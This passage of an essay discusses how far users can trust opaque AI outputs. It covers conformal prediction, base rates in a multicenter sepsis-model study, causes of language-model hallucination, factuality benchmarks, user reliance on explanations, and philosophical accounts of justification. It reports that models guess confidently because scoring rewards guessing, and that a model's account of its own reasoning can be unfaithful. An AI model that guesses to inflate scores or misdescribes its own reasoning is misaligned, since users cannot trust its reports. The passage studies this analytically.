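But the guarantee is an average over cases. If 90% of patients have a common form of a disease and their sets contain the right answer 95% of the time, the sets for the other 10% could contain it only 45% of the time, and the overall figure would still be 90%. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) gives the example of predicting how strongly drug candidates bind to a target, where the sets can reach the promised average while understating the uncertainty for some compounds.

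*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the coverage guarantee is also an average over the past cases the analyst might have collected. With only nine cases, her highest score could easily happen to be low, which would make the sets too small for every later patient. At α = 0.1, there is about a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that her sets will be right less than 80% of the time from then on. Collecting more past cases makes this less likely.

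A third average, over sets of different sizes, is easier to overlook. Suppose that 40 of 100 sets contain every possible answer and the other 60 contain just one. The 40 large sets can't be wrong, so all ten expected errors could fall among the other 60, which would then be right only 83% of the time. A doctor who acts only on single-answer sets therefore can't rely on the 90%.

Users would prefer a guarantee for each case, but nobody can provide one without further assumptions. When the answer is a number, such as a blood pressure, *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) reports that no method can do this with finite sets. The past cases probably include nobody with exactly this patient's measurements, and if patients like her could have any blood pressure at all, only a set containing every value would be safe. A hospital with enough past cases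 in each group it cares about can build sets separately for each group, which gives a guarantee for the group but not for each patient.

### How common the condition is

Users often read a model's accuracy as the probability that its latest output is right. Suppose a model detects 90% of the people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 95% of those who don't (its specificity). How likely a positive result is to be true depends on how many of the people tested are ill:

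| Of 10,000 people tested | 1% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a positive result | 90 | 1,800 |
| Healthy, with a positive result | 495 | 400 |
| Share of positive results that are true | 15% | 82% |

The last row is the positive predictive value (PPV). With r for the share of people who are ill, the general formula is

PPV = sensitivity · r / (sensitivity · r + (1 − specificity) · (1 − r))

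The model is the same in both columns. It produces so many false alarms in the first because there are 99 healthy people for every ill one, and it wrongly flags 5% of the healthy people. The error rate for negative results changes less, from about 0.1% in the first column to 2.6% in the second.

A calibrated confidence can also become wrong when a model is used on a different population. Suppose a model reports an 80% probability of disease and is calibrated in a clinic where 20% of patients are ill. Its report multiplies the odds of disease by 16, from 1 to 4 to 4 to 1. In a town where 1% of people are ill, the same evidence raises the odds from 1 to 99 to 16 to 99. The probability is then about 14%, but the model will still report 80% unless somebody adjusts it. This correction assumes that the model's scores are distributed the same way among ill people in both places, and likewise among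 healthy people. Conformal sets also lose their guarantee, because the new patients aren't exchangeable with the old ones.

### A sepsis model in four health systems

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells hospital software, offers a model that gives each patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. As of August 2025, 731 US hospitals were using its second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated that version on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

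| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Score that catches 60% | Specificity | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

MetroHealth had the highest specificity, but a larger share of alerts were right in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. If sepsis had been as common at MetroHealth as in Oregon, and the model had separated patients with sepsis from those without it just as well, about half of the alerts at MetroHealth would have been right.

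Base rates don't explain everything, though. Michigan and Emory had similar rates of sepsis, yet alerts at Emory were right nearly twice as often. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital, where patients are often more complicated. At Emory 72% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

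The score is not a percentage chance of sepsis either. At MetroHealth, 20% of the patients whose score reached 35 or more went on to develop sepsis, and the share was also below the cutoff score in each of the other systems. One likely reason is that the model scores patients repeatedly, which gives a healthy patient many chances to reach the cutoff. Another evaluation of the same model, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found that 14.5% of flagged patients developed sepsis. But only about 4% of the individual scores above the cutoff were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A nurse who hears that the alerts are right 14.5% of the time may not realise that the figure is for patients, not alerts.

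The results could overstate the model's accuracy, because Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly from doctors' orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompted those orders could make a patient more likely to be counted as having sepsis. They argue that this effect was probably small, because the hospitals already had an earlier version of the model and their sepsis rates didn't change.

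That earlier version was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts about the patient and is much simpler than the set of decision trees that replaced it. The new model did better at every site, so the old one's simplicity didn't make it more reliable. But one suspected cause of the old model's trouble is easy to see in its inputs. It used antibiotics as a predictor, and a doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already. A model that depends on the doctor's suspicion can look accurate in a test but add little at the bedside. Knowing what a model relies on therefore helps people predict where its record will stop applying, even when that record is the main reason to trust it.

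### Why language models guess

A language model usually answers in plain sentences that don't indicate how confident it is, so its wrong answers read much like its right ones. Researchers call its plausible falsehoods hallucinations. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, though it was told to answer only if it knew. The paper traces such answers to two stages of training.

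In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Suppose its training data contain a million birthdays but not Kalai's. Birthdays follow no pattern that would let the model work out the missing one, so the best it can do is give each day a probability of about 1/365. But when the model writes an answer, it picks one date and states it without mentioning the uncertainty in those probabilities. That answer will be wrong about 364 times out of 365.

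Kalai and colleagues generalise this by treating the model as a judge of statements. They imagine a test that mixes true statements and random false ones in equal numbers, and count the model as accepting a statement if it gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate when writing ≥ 2 · (error rate when judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for birthdays, and δ measures a kind of miscalibration that pretraining tends to make small. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements should be wrong in about 20% of what it writes. The result assumes that the training data contain no errors, so real data could raise the error rate.

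"Why Language Models Hallucinate" estimates how many arbitrary facts a model will get wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If a birdwatcher has seen many species only once, there are probably many more she hasn't seen. Models rarely get national capitals wrong because those appear many times in the data.

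Later training could teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages this. Suppose a model can reliably answer 60 of a test's 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 40, it gets 60 right and none wrong. Most tests count only right answers, so guessing earns a higher score. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

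They propose that tests state a confidence threshold t, and take off t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With t at 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure then expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points from answering, and one that is 70% sure expects −0.2, so it should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. (How sure a user needs to be depends on what a mistake would cost her.)

Other researchers put more weight on human ratings. Developers commonly train models to produce answers that people rate highly, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Both causes fit GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions was well calibrated after pretraining but much less so after later training. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a third account, based on a proof by Xu and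 colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program with a database and a calculator could answer the questions it covers and otherwise say "I don't know". The two claims are compatible if Xu's result concerns models that must always answer. Even then, a user would want to know how often a model abstains when it should.

The scoring explanation is plausible, but the evidence that tests reward guessing is stronger than the evidence that changing them would cure it. In a follow-up, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave four models 4,326 factual questions and told them how the scoring worked. When a wrong answer cost 3 points, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, which means that fewer than 75% of the answers they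 gave were right and that they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model about the penalty made it abstain more often, but not nearly enough.

### How often current models are wrong

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, scores them on factual questions in fields such as law, health and engineering. Each right answer adds a point, each wrong one subtracts a point, and declining to answer leaves the score unchanged. Net scores range from −100 to 100. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first in early November 2026 with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%.

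These figures, together with the test's "hallucination rate", allow an estimate of how often each model is right when it commits itself:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Right, out of all right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | about 36% | about 93% |

Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly, but a definite answer from Gemini 4 Carbon deserves more confidence. A user with no other source might prefer Fable 5.1, while one who can look things up might prefer Gemini 4 Carbon.

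The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers wrongly when it should have declined. The rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and about 69% for Fable 5.1, but this doesn't mean that 69% of Fable's answers are wrong. A model can get a low rate by declining often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score was outside the top three, which implies that it got fewer than half of the questions right.

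Models have improved quickly on this test. When it appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best, Gemini 3 Pro, got 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had reached 44. (Scores on the newer version are not comparable, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.) But a model that gives more right answers isn't always more cautious. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 had the most right answers, 57%, but a net score of only 20, so it must have got about 37% wrong. Anthropic reported in September that its Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right and more wrong answers, for a slightly lower net score.

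The test doesn't measure how confident models are, so it can't show whether answers that a model calls 80% certain are right 80% of the time. Its averages also cover thousands of questions that Artificial Analysis had a language model write from academic and industry sources. As with the sepsis alerts, these averages are a rough guide to a particular user's questions. Someone who asks about obscure people should expect more errors than someone who asks about capital cities.

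### What users do with confidence and explanations

Good information about reliability helps only if people use it to follow right outputs and reject wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance. An explanation might instead make people follow both right and wrong outputs more often. Whether that improves their decisions depends on how often the model is right. Suppose users answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help and give the opposite answer whenever they reject its advice. Suppose also that explanations raise the share of its right answers they follow from 70% to 80%, and the share of its wrong answers they follow from 50% to 60%.

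| Model's accuracy | Users' accuracy without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 66% | 72% |
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 30% | 56% | 52% |

The explanations don't make users better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between how often users follow right answers and how often they follow wrong ones is 20 percentage points with or without explanations. The explanations improve users' results when the model is good and worsen them when it is bad. Users of the good model would do even better if they always followed it.

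According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues found that language models' explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Showing sources, or letting people notice inconsistencies in the answer, reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they saw its default explanations. In another study, people who saw an unfaithful explanation by itself trusted it as much as a genuine one. A user therefore can't expect to tell from reading a model's account of how it added 36 and 59 whether the account is made up.

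In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 208 people made decisions with advice from an AI system. One group saw explanations of the system's uncertainty, another saw explanations of its verdicts, and a third saw none. The explanations made no detectable difference to people's confidence in their own decisions, which averaged 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 respectively on a scale from 1 to 7, or to how much they reported relying on the system.

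The certainty the system displayed did affect people's confidence. Whether it was high or low accounted for 12% of the variance in confidence that other effects did not explain (a partial eta squared of 0.12), while whether the advice was correct accounted for 3%. The effects were small in points, with people about a quarter of a point more confident when the system displayed high certainty and about a seventh of a point more confident when it was right. If people base their confidence more on the number on the screen than on the quality of the advice, a badly calibrated number will mislead them. But the experiment measured how people felt, and people can feel sure of a decision without having followed the advice.

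Displayed confidence mattered less in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people who answered questions together with a computer and could switch to its answer. The computer's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched, but explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. One reason may be that a person can check a quoted clue against the question but cannot check a confidence figure that way. This also fits Kim and colleagues' finding about sources.

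However, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they gave the answer little support. Presumably a link helps people check the answer only if they open it, but its presence is reassuring either way.

Designers have also tried to make people more careful, for instance by highlighting the words a model was least sure of or by withholding its direct answer. According to *PaperTrail* (2026), both reduce over-reliance, but people often take longer and don't reliably get better at deciding when to follow the model. They accept fewer wrong answers partly because they accept fewer answers overall. Simple disclaimers that stay on the screen can also reduce over-reliance. These results come from laboratory experiments, where people know that somebody is studying how they treat the advice. A worker late in the day may just accept it.

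Without such help, a user may ask the same question twice. Research described in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) found that people respond more to whether a model's answers are consistent than to whether they are correct. Inconsistency is a good warning, since at most one of the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave could have been right. In their 2026 experiment, Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and decline if the answers disagreed, which reduced its errors but also lost some right answers. Agreement is weaker evidence, because a model that learned a common misconception from its training data will repeat it every time it is asked.

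## Should users accept outputs as contingent truths?

Someone who knows how often a model is right still has to decide how to treat its next answer. One piece of advice is to treat it as "a contingent truth, not a certainty". The idea behind this is sensible, but the phrase conflates what kind of truth the output would be with how strong the evidence for it is.

### Could it have been otherwise, and could it be wrong?

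A truth is contingent if it could have been otherwise. If a patient has pneumonia, that is a contingent truth, because she might never have caught the infection. A truth is necessary if it could not have been otherwise, as with the truths of mathematics. Certainty is about evidence, and a person can be certain when her evidence warrants the highest degree of confidence. So the opposite of contingent is necessary, the opposite of certain is uncertain, and all four combinations occur:

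| | Almost no room for doubt | Room for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Contingent | The patient talking to the doctor is alive | She has pneumonia, according to a model |
| Necessary | 7 is a prime number | A 300-digit number is prime, according to a quick test |

Someone can be wrong about a necessary truth. In the 17th century, Pierre de Fermat thought that 4,294,967,297 was prime, and nobody found its factors, 641 and 6,700,417, until Leonhard Euler did in 1732. The number could never have been prime, but Fermat couldn't tell that from his evidence.

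Computers often use the Miller–Rabin test to check whether a large number is prime. To test this number, n, the computer picks a smaller starting number and squares it repeatedly, keeping only the remainder after dividing by n each time. If n is prime, the remainder must reach n − 1 within 31 squarings from any starting number except 1. Starting from 2, five squarings give 4,294,967,296, which is n − 1, so n passes although it isn't prime. Starting from 3, the remainder never reaches n − 1, which proves that n isn't prime.

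For any odd number that isn't prime, at most a quarter of the possible starting numbers let it pass the primality test. About one odd 300-digit number in 345 is prime. If a randomly chosen one passes with five random starting numbers, the probability that it is prime is at least about 75%. After ten passes, the probability is above 99.9%. Whether the number is prime isn't a matter of chance, but the tester's confidence should still rise with each pass.

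Some outputs of opaque models are necessarily true or false, and others are contingently so. A theorem in one of OpenAI's unformalised manuscripts is a necessary truth if it is true, so calling it a contingent truth gets the mathematics wrong and doesn't express the reader's doubt. The phrase fits a diagnosis better, but to call a diagnosis a truth is still to say that it is true. If a model diagnoses pneumonia and the patient doesn't have it, the output is a contingent falsehood, and the doctor doesn't know in advance whether it is true.

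### Four ways to treat an output

The sensible idea is that users should accept an output provisionally. Philosophers distinguish acceptance from belief. L. Jonathan Cohen treated belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using it as a premise. A defence lawyer can accept that her client is innocent for the length of a trial without believing it. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" on a screen has at least four options:

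| Attitude | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| Full belief | Treats the question as settled and stops looking for other causes |
| Provisional acceptance | Plans treatment around the diagnosis, and reopens the question if a condition she relied on fails |
| Acceptance for action only | Prescribes antibiotics because they are cheap and fairly safe, without taking a view on the diagnosis |
| Refusal | Decides as if the model had reported nothing |

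A doctor who provisionally accepts a model's diagnosis of pneumonia and one who only acts on it may both prescribe antibiotics. If the antibiotics fail, the first doctor, who expected them to work, has reason to doubt the diagnosis she relied on. The second might have prescribed them for only a 30% chance of pneumonia, so she has little to revise.

Provisional acceptance is useful only if the user can say what it depends on. Nearly every belief might be wrong, so knowing that an output might be wrong doesn't tell her when to change her mind. For the doctor, the conditions might be that this patient resembles the people in the model's test data, that the hospital still runs the tested version, that nothing else she knows points strongly to another illness, and that the evidence is strong enough given the harm a mistake would do. If any of these conditions fails, she has a reason to reconsider.

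### Does a user need to know why?

On a strict view, users should not accept an opaque model's outputs even provisionally. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) sets out the "justification problem", according to which clinicians who can't understand the reasoning behind a recommendation are not justified in accepting it. Holm (2023) defends the Explanation View, on which clinicians need access to an explanation of why the system produced its output, against the Validation View, on which it is enough for the system to have passed established tests of safety and reliability.

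In *Beyond Transparency*, the philosopher Durán (2026) states the demand for transparency more precisely. Under this demand, a person is justified in believing an output if somebody has shown, directly or indirectly, how the algorithm reached it, and the person has reasons to think the algorithm really did reach it that way. One tool for showing this is LIME, which fits a simple model to a complex one's behaviour around a single case. If a system predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and a headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

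Durán rejects this as an account of justification, and his main example is a study by Wu and Zhang from 2016. They trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to separate people with criminal convictions, or wanted for crimes, from everyone else. When they gave the photographs random labels instead, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. It scored 0.954 on a measure called AUC. (Durán reads this as being right about 95% of the time. In fact it means that if one photograph comes from each group, the network ranks the pair correctly about 95% of the time.)

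If an analyst showed exactly which distances between the eyes and curves of the mouth led the network to call a man a criminal, that would explain the output. Durán argues that it still would not justify believing the man was a criminal, because facial traits are no evidence of crime.

That is right, but the example also shows that an explanation can quickly discredit an output, even though it can't make the output credible. If users learned from the explanation that the network relied on the curve of the mouth, they would ask whether the people in one set of photographs had been smiling, a possibility that critics of the study did raise.

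### Justification by reliability

Durán's alternative, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, whether or not the believer understands that process. People trust their eyesight, for example, without needing to know how it works. Durán and Nico Formanek developed the idea for computer simulations in 2018, using signs of reliability such as validation against real data, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Under the 2026 version, which covers machine learning, an output is justified if and only if a reliable system generated it, and a system is reliable if most of its outputs are true, or at least scientifically valid.

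Durán sorts the signs of reliability, which he calls reliability indicators, into three types:

| Type of indicator | A sign of reliability | A sign of unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | The predicted course of a disease matches the records of earlier, similar patients | Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave overdoses, had poorly tested software and cryptic error messages |
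| Scientific practice | BenevolentAI, a system for finding drugs, builds in known relations between diseases, genes and drugs | Wu and Zhang's network had no connection to anything researchers know about crime |
| Social assessment | Other scientists debate an output and agree on when it holds | Doctors reject a system's assumptions about how hospitals treat patients |

In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. Another researcher, Favalli, warned that the drug could weaken the body's defences against viruses, which would be dangerous for patients whose immune systems were already weak. Richardson's team largely accepted this limitation and continued the research. Randomised trials later found fewer deaths among hospital patients who received the drug. Durán thinks that debate of this kind helps justify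 an output, and that good technical performance is necessary but never enough.

Following Catherine Elgin, he also takes a true output to be one that is adequate for the purpose at hand, and he describes claims of reliability as provisional and open to correction. This is close to provisional acceptance. But adequacy is a poor substitute for truth when the output is that a patient has a tumour, because whether the output was adequate for the doctor's purposes is a different question from whether the tumour is there.

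The indicators depend more on knowledge of the model's internal workings than Durán suggests. Judging whether a system implements accepted scientific concepts requires knowing what it implements. With BenevolentAI, people can see this in the graph they built, but with a deep network they often can't, for the same reasons that make it opaque. This type of evidence is therefore weakest for opaque models, where users need it most.

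One of Durán's own cases illustrates the same point. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that predicted which pneumonia patients were at risk of dying. In the data, patients with asthma appeared to be at low risk, because doctors had been sending them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If a hospital had sent asthmatic patients home on that basis, some would have died. Testing the models' accuracy on past patients would not have revealed the problem. The researchers found it by reading a simple rule-based model trained on the same records, and they worried that their more accurate neural network had learned the same thing.

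Durán admits that he can't yet say how to weigh the indicators or what to do when they conflict. This is a large gap, because two assessors who applied the same list to the same system could reach opposite verdicts about whether its users are justified if one gave more weight to accuracy and the other to scientific grounding.

### Which cases belong to the record?

Durán takes reliability to be a system's propensity to produce true outputs across "an appropriate range of cases", rather than its track record. Whether a system counts as reliable then depends on which range is appropriate. Epistemologists have raised the same objection, the generality problem, against reliabilism in general.

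Suppose a model has given 10,000 diagnoses and 9,000 were right. It was right about 95% of the 8,000 patients under 75 and 70% of the 2,000 older ones. Among the 20 older patients with a rare blood disorder, it was right half the time. A new patient is 80 and has the disorder. The process that produced her diagnosis is 90%, 70% or 50% reliable, depending on how one describes it. A description narrow enough to fit only her would make it either 100% or 0% reliable.

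A practical answer is to use the narrowest class that has enough cases, but narrower classes have fewer cases. With 10 right out of 20, the model's true accuracy on such patients could plausibly be between about 28% and 72%. With 1,400 right out of 2,000, the 70% figure is accurate to within about two points, but most of those patients didn't have the disorder. No formula determines which figure the doctor should use.

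Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only in some settings. His example, IBM's Watson for Oncology, recommended cancer treatments. It did well in the United States, though he notes reports that IBM exaggerated some of its claims. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched what local doctors judged best. This comparison measures agreement rather than accuracy, since local doctors can be wrong. Even so, a Danish hospital would have been unwise to rely on the American record.

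An update can also change the range of relevant cases. *Update Opacity* (2026) imagines a system that helps to decide how urgently patients need care. A provider's update changes how it treats elderly patients, and four days later a registrar who hasn't heard of the change follows its advice to monitor a patient who needs more than that, and the patient gets worse. The provider can show that the system stayed within its approved limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the registrar knew about the change. The paper proposes that an update which alters behaviour by more than a set amount should trigger a notice to the hospital and, through it, to the system's users. Without such a notice, the registrar provisionally accepts the advice on a condition that no longer holds, and he has no way to find out.

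Opacity matters even if justification requires only reliability. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes it harder to ensure that a model will generalise, or harder for clinicians and machines to decide well together. For example, anyone who knew that Epic's earlier sepsis model used antibiotics as a predictor had a reason to doubt that its test results would carry over to clinical use. Such knowledge alone doesn't justify an output, but it helps a user choose the right class of cases for judging the model's reliability.

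### Reliable, but not knowledge

A user with a reliable model and the right class of cases might still not know that an output is true. In *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) discuss a doctor who uses an opaque AI system to predict a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, and his resulting belief is true. They argue that he still doesn't know it, because he was lucky.

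The argument relies on the idea that knowledge has to be safe, meaning that the belief couldn't easily have been false. Someone who looks at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time has a true belief but doesn't know the time, since the clock would have misled her a minute later. The doctor's system is working, unlike the clock. But AI systems sometimes malfunction, he can't check the output, and because the system is opaque, he can't tell from its reasons whether something has gone wrong. Schmidt and colleagues propose a version of the condition, called Safety*, that considers what could easily have happened from the doctor's own perspective. From that perspective, his belief could easily have been false, however well the system performs on average.

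High reliability doesn't refute this, because a belief can be very likely to be true without being knowledge. A woman with one ticket in a lottery of a million can be 99.9999% sure that her ticket will lose, but most people would still deny that she knows it before the draw.

A more serious objection is that the argument may also rule out knowledge we normally accept. Doctors rely every day on blood analysers that they can't check and couldn't explain. If the argument implies that they don't know a patient's potassium level, its standard is so strict that failing it hardly matters. A defender could answer that technicians test the analyser every morning on samples with known values and understand how it fails. That seems right, but the difference then lies in the available checks, and a hospital could similarly test an opaque model on the records of patients whose outcomes are already known.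 The cancer case is hard mainly because recurrence can take years to appear, so the check would always lag behind the system.

Another objection concerns the doctor's perspective. If the hospital maintains the system well and malfunctions are very rare, an observer who knows this could say that the doctor's belief was safe all along. A reliabilist would agree and credit the doctor with knowledge. The disagreement is over whether the doctor must be able to rule out a malfunction herself in order to know, or whether it is enough that a malfunction was unlikely, and no experiment on the system could settle it.

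It is also unclear what the doctor's true belief is about. If the system outputs a 30% risk, the cancer will either return or not, and neither outcome makes the 30% false. The belief is true if about 30% of relevantly similar patients relapse, which again raises the question of which patients are relevantly similar.

Whoever is right about knowledge, the argument isn't a reason to reject outputs. The lottery player doesn't know that she has lost, but she would still be foolish to spend her winnings in advance. Likewise, the doctor may have excellent reasons to plan around a high risk estimate without knowing that it is correct. If Schmidt and colleagues are right, he should keep the question open, which is a reason to accept the estimate provisionally rather than fully believe it.

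### Trusting experts and trusting models

People already rely on reasoning they can't follow. *AI and the expert* (Ross, 2022) points out that someone can responsibly evacuate her home because of a hurricane forecast without understanding meteorology. A patient would need something like a doctor's training to follow a doctor's full reasoning. Ross argues that laypeople's reliance on experts can serve as a blueprint for using opaque AI. On this view, people want transparency mainly as a sign that a system deserves trust, and if they can establish its trustworthiness in other ways, using an opaque system may be ethically permissible.

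The comparison fails in one respect. The meteorologist's reasoning is opaque to the homeowner, but another meteorologist can examine it and object. When nobody can say why a network produced its output, no expert can check the output that way.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, raises a related worry about trust. Scientists work in teams in which no one can vouch for all the results, so they have to trust one another. Koskinen means trust in a strong sense that applies only to people, because only people can take responsibility. A rope that snaps can disappoint a climber but can't betray her. Scientists also rely on instruments, and Koskinen thinks the accepted view of trust in science allows this as long as some trustworthy person understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. Nobody can understand an opaque AI system in this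 way, so scientists who use one rely on it blindly. She considers treating the system as a kind of agent, or treating the scientist and the system together as one extended agent, and finds that neither option fits the accepted view.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) replies that people can take appropriate responsibility for opaque systems. Any conclusion that goes beyond the data may be wrong, even one reached by humans alone, so demanding full transparency before trusting an AI system may be asking too much. The history of medicine supports this view. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone knew how it relieves pain, yet a manufacturer could still answer for its purity, its dose and the evidence that it worked. A developer can likewise answer for how it tested a model. But that responsibility covers only what the developer tested, and in the case of the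 registrar and the elderly patient, it did not clearly belong to anyone.

Søgaard, who traced inference-opacity to size, adds that human reasons are opaque too. Crooked Timber goes further and allows that people are sometimes opaque to themselves. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found good evidence of this in a well-known 1970s experiment, in which they asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Shoppers strongly preferred the pair on the far right, but when asked why, they talked about quality, and none mentioned its position. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59 looks like the same kind of mistake.

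It would be odd, then, to reject models simply because their accounts of themselves are unreliable. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* grants that a radiologist who recognises a lesion at a glance can't state her grounds, but argues that in diagnosis her opacity differs from a model's, partly because people can question her and hold her to account. A doctor can mention an old injury and see whether the radiologist changes her mind. A chatbot will also reply when questioned, but its reply may have little to do with how it reached its original answer.

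### When the doctor and the model disagree

Being able to question a colleague is most clearly valuable in a disagreement. Suppose a doctor is 70% confident that a growth is harmless, a model gives an 80% probability that it is cancer, and without either opinion the chances would be even. If the two estimates rest on separate evidence, their odds multiply. The model's odds of cancer are 4 to 1 and the doctor's are 3 to 7, which gives 12 to 7, or a probability of about 63%. If the model's estimate already reflects everything the doctor saw, and more, she should adopt its 80%. If the model classified a scar from an earlier biopsy as a tumour, she should ignore its estimate and return to her own 30%.

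The doctor can't choose between these numbers without knowing what the model responded to. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* calls this the reconciliation problem, and *Data over dialogue* similarly says that opacity weakens clinicians' ability to test outputs against their own knowledge. *Critical Engagement* adds that if practitioners had access to a model's reasons, they could assess them as they would a colleague's and improve their own judgement. This assumes that the reasons are faithful, since a persuasive but invented reason would lead the doctor to choose the wrong number with more confidence.

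The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that there is a general black-box problem. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argued that people want interpretable models as a means to other ends, chiefly justification, avoiding discrimination and settling disagreements, and that there are often other ways to achieve these. A hospital could look up past cases in which its doctors and the model disagreed. If the model was right in 130 out of 200, a doctor who disagrees with it should be about 65% confident that the model is right, even without knowing anything about how it works.

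The same approach can expose discrimination. Ross notes that a system can in effect judge people by race by combining facts such as their postcode and university, even if its developers removed race from the data. Comparing decisions across racial groups would reveal the pattern, but this requires records of race, and a difference in outcomes doesn't by itself show its cause.

Krishnan's advice to ask what the explanation is for seems sound, and it undermines the view that opacity is always a defect. Her alternatives work less well for unusual cases. The 65% is an average over 200 disagreements, and if the model was wrong in most of those that involved a scar, a doctor should not defer to it when there is a scar. Someone has to notice the problem with scars first, which is easier for a person who knows what the model uses to make its predictions.

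David Weinberger, who writes about technology and knowledge, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. In *Everyday Chaos* (2019), he suggests that machine learning works without explanations because the world is more complex than the neat laws people prefer. On this view, an inexplicable model that predicts well may describe the world more accurately than a simple theory. He may be right about some subjects, such as judging which of two photographs shows a happier child, where nobody should expect a short rule.

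But a model's inexplicability can't be purely a reflection of the world. The two perceptrons that saw the same examples in a different order classified a new case in opposite ways, and they can't both be right. When equally accurate models disagree, part of what nobody can explain is an accident of training, and a user would be wrong to take that part for a deep fact about the world.

### How sure is sure enough?

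Even a user who has settled on a probability must decide whether it is high enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the output is right. Let B be the benefit of acting on it if it is right, and C the cost of acting on it if it is wrong, both compared with not acting. Acting is better on average when

p · B > (1 − p) · C

which rearranges to

p > C / (C + B)

If acting on a wrong output does nine times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, the threshold for acting is a 90% probability that the output is right. A surgeon in that position should not operate based on an output that is 80% likely to be right.

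The threshold can also be very low. Suppose blocking a legitimate payment costs a bank £10 in phone calls and lost goodwill, and blocking a fraudulent one saves £190. The threshold for blocking is then 10/200, or 5%. If the model gives a payment a 10% chance of being fraudulent, the bank should block it, even though it should believe the payment is probably legitimate. This is acceptance for action only, which is why acting on an output is poor evidence that anybody believes it.

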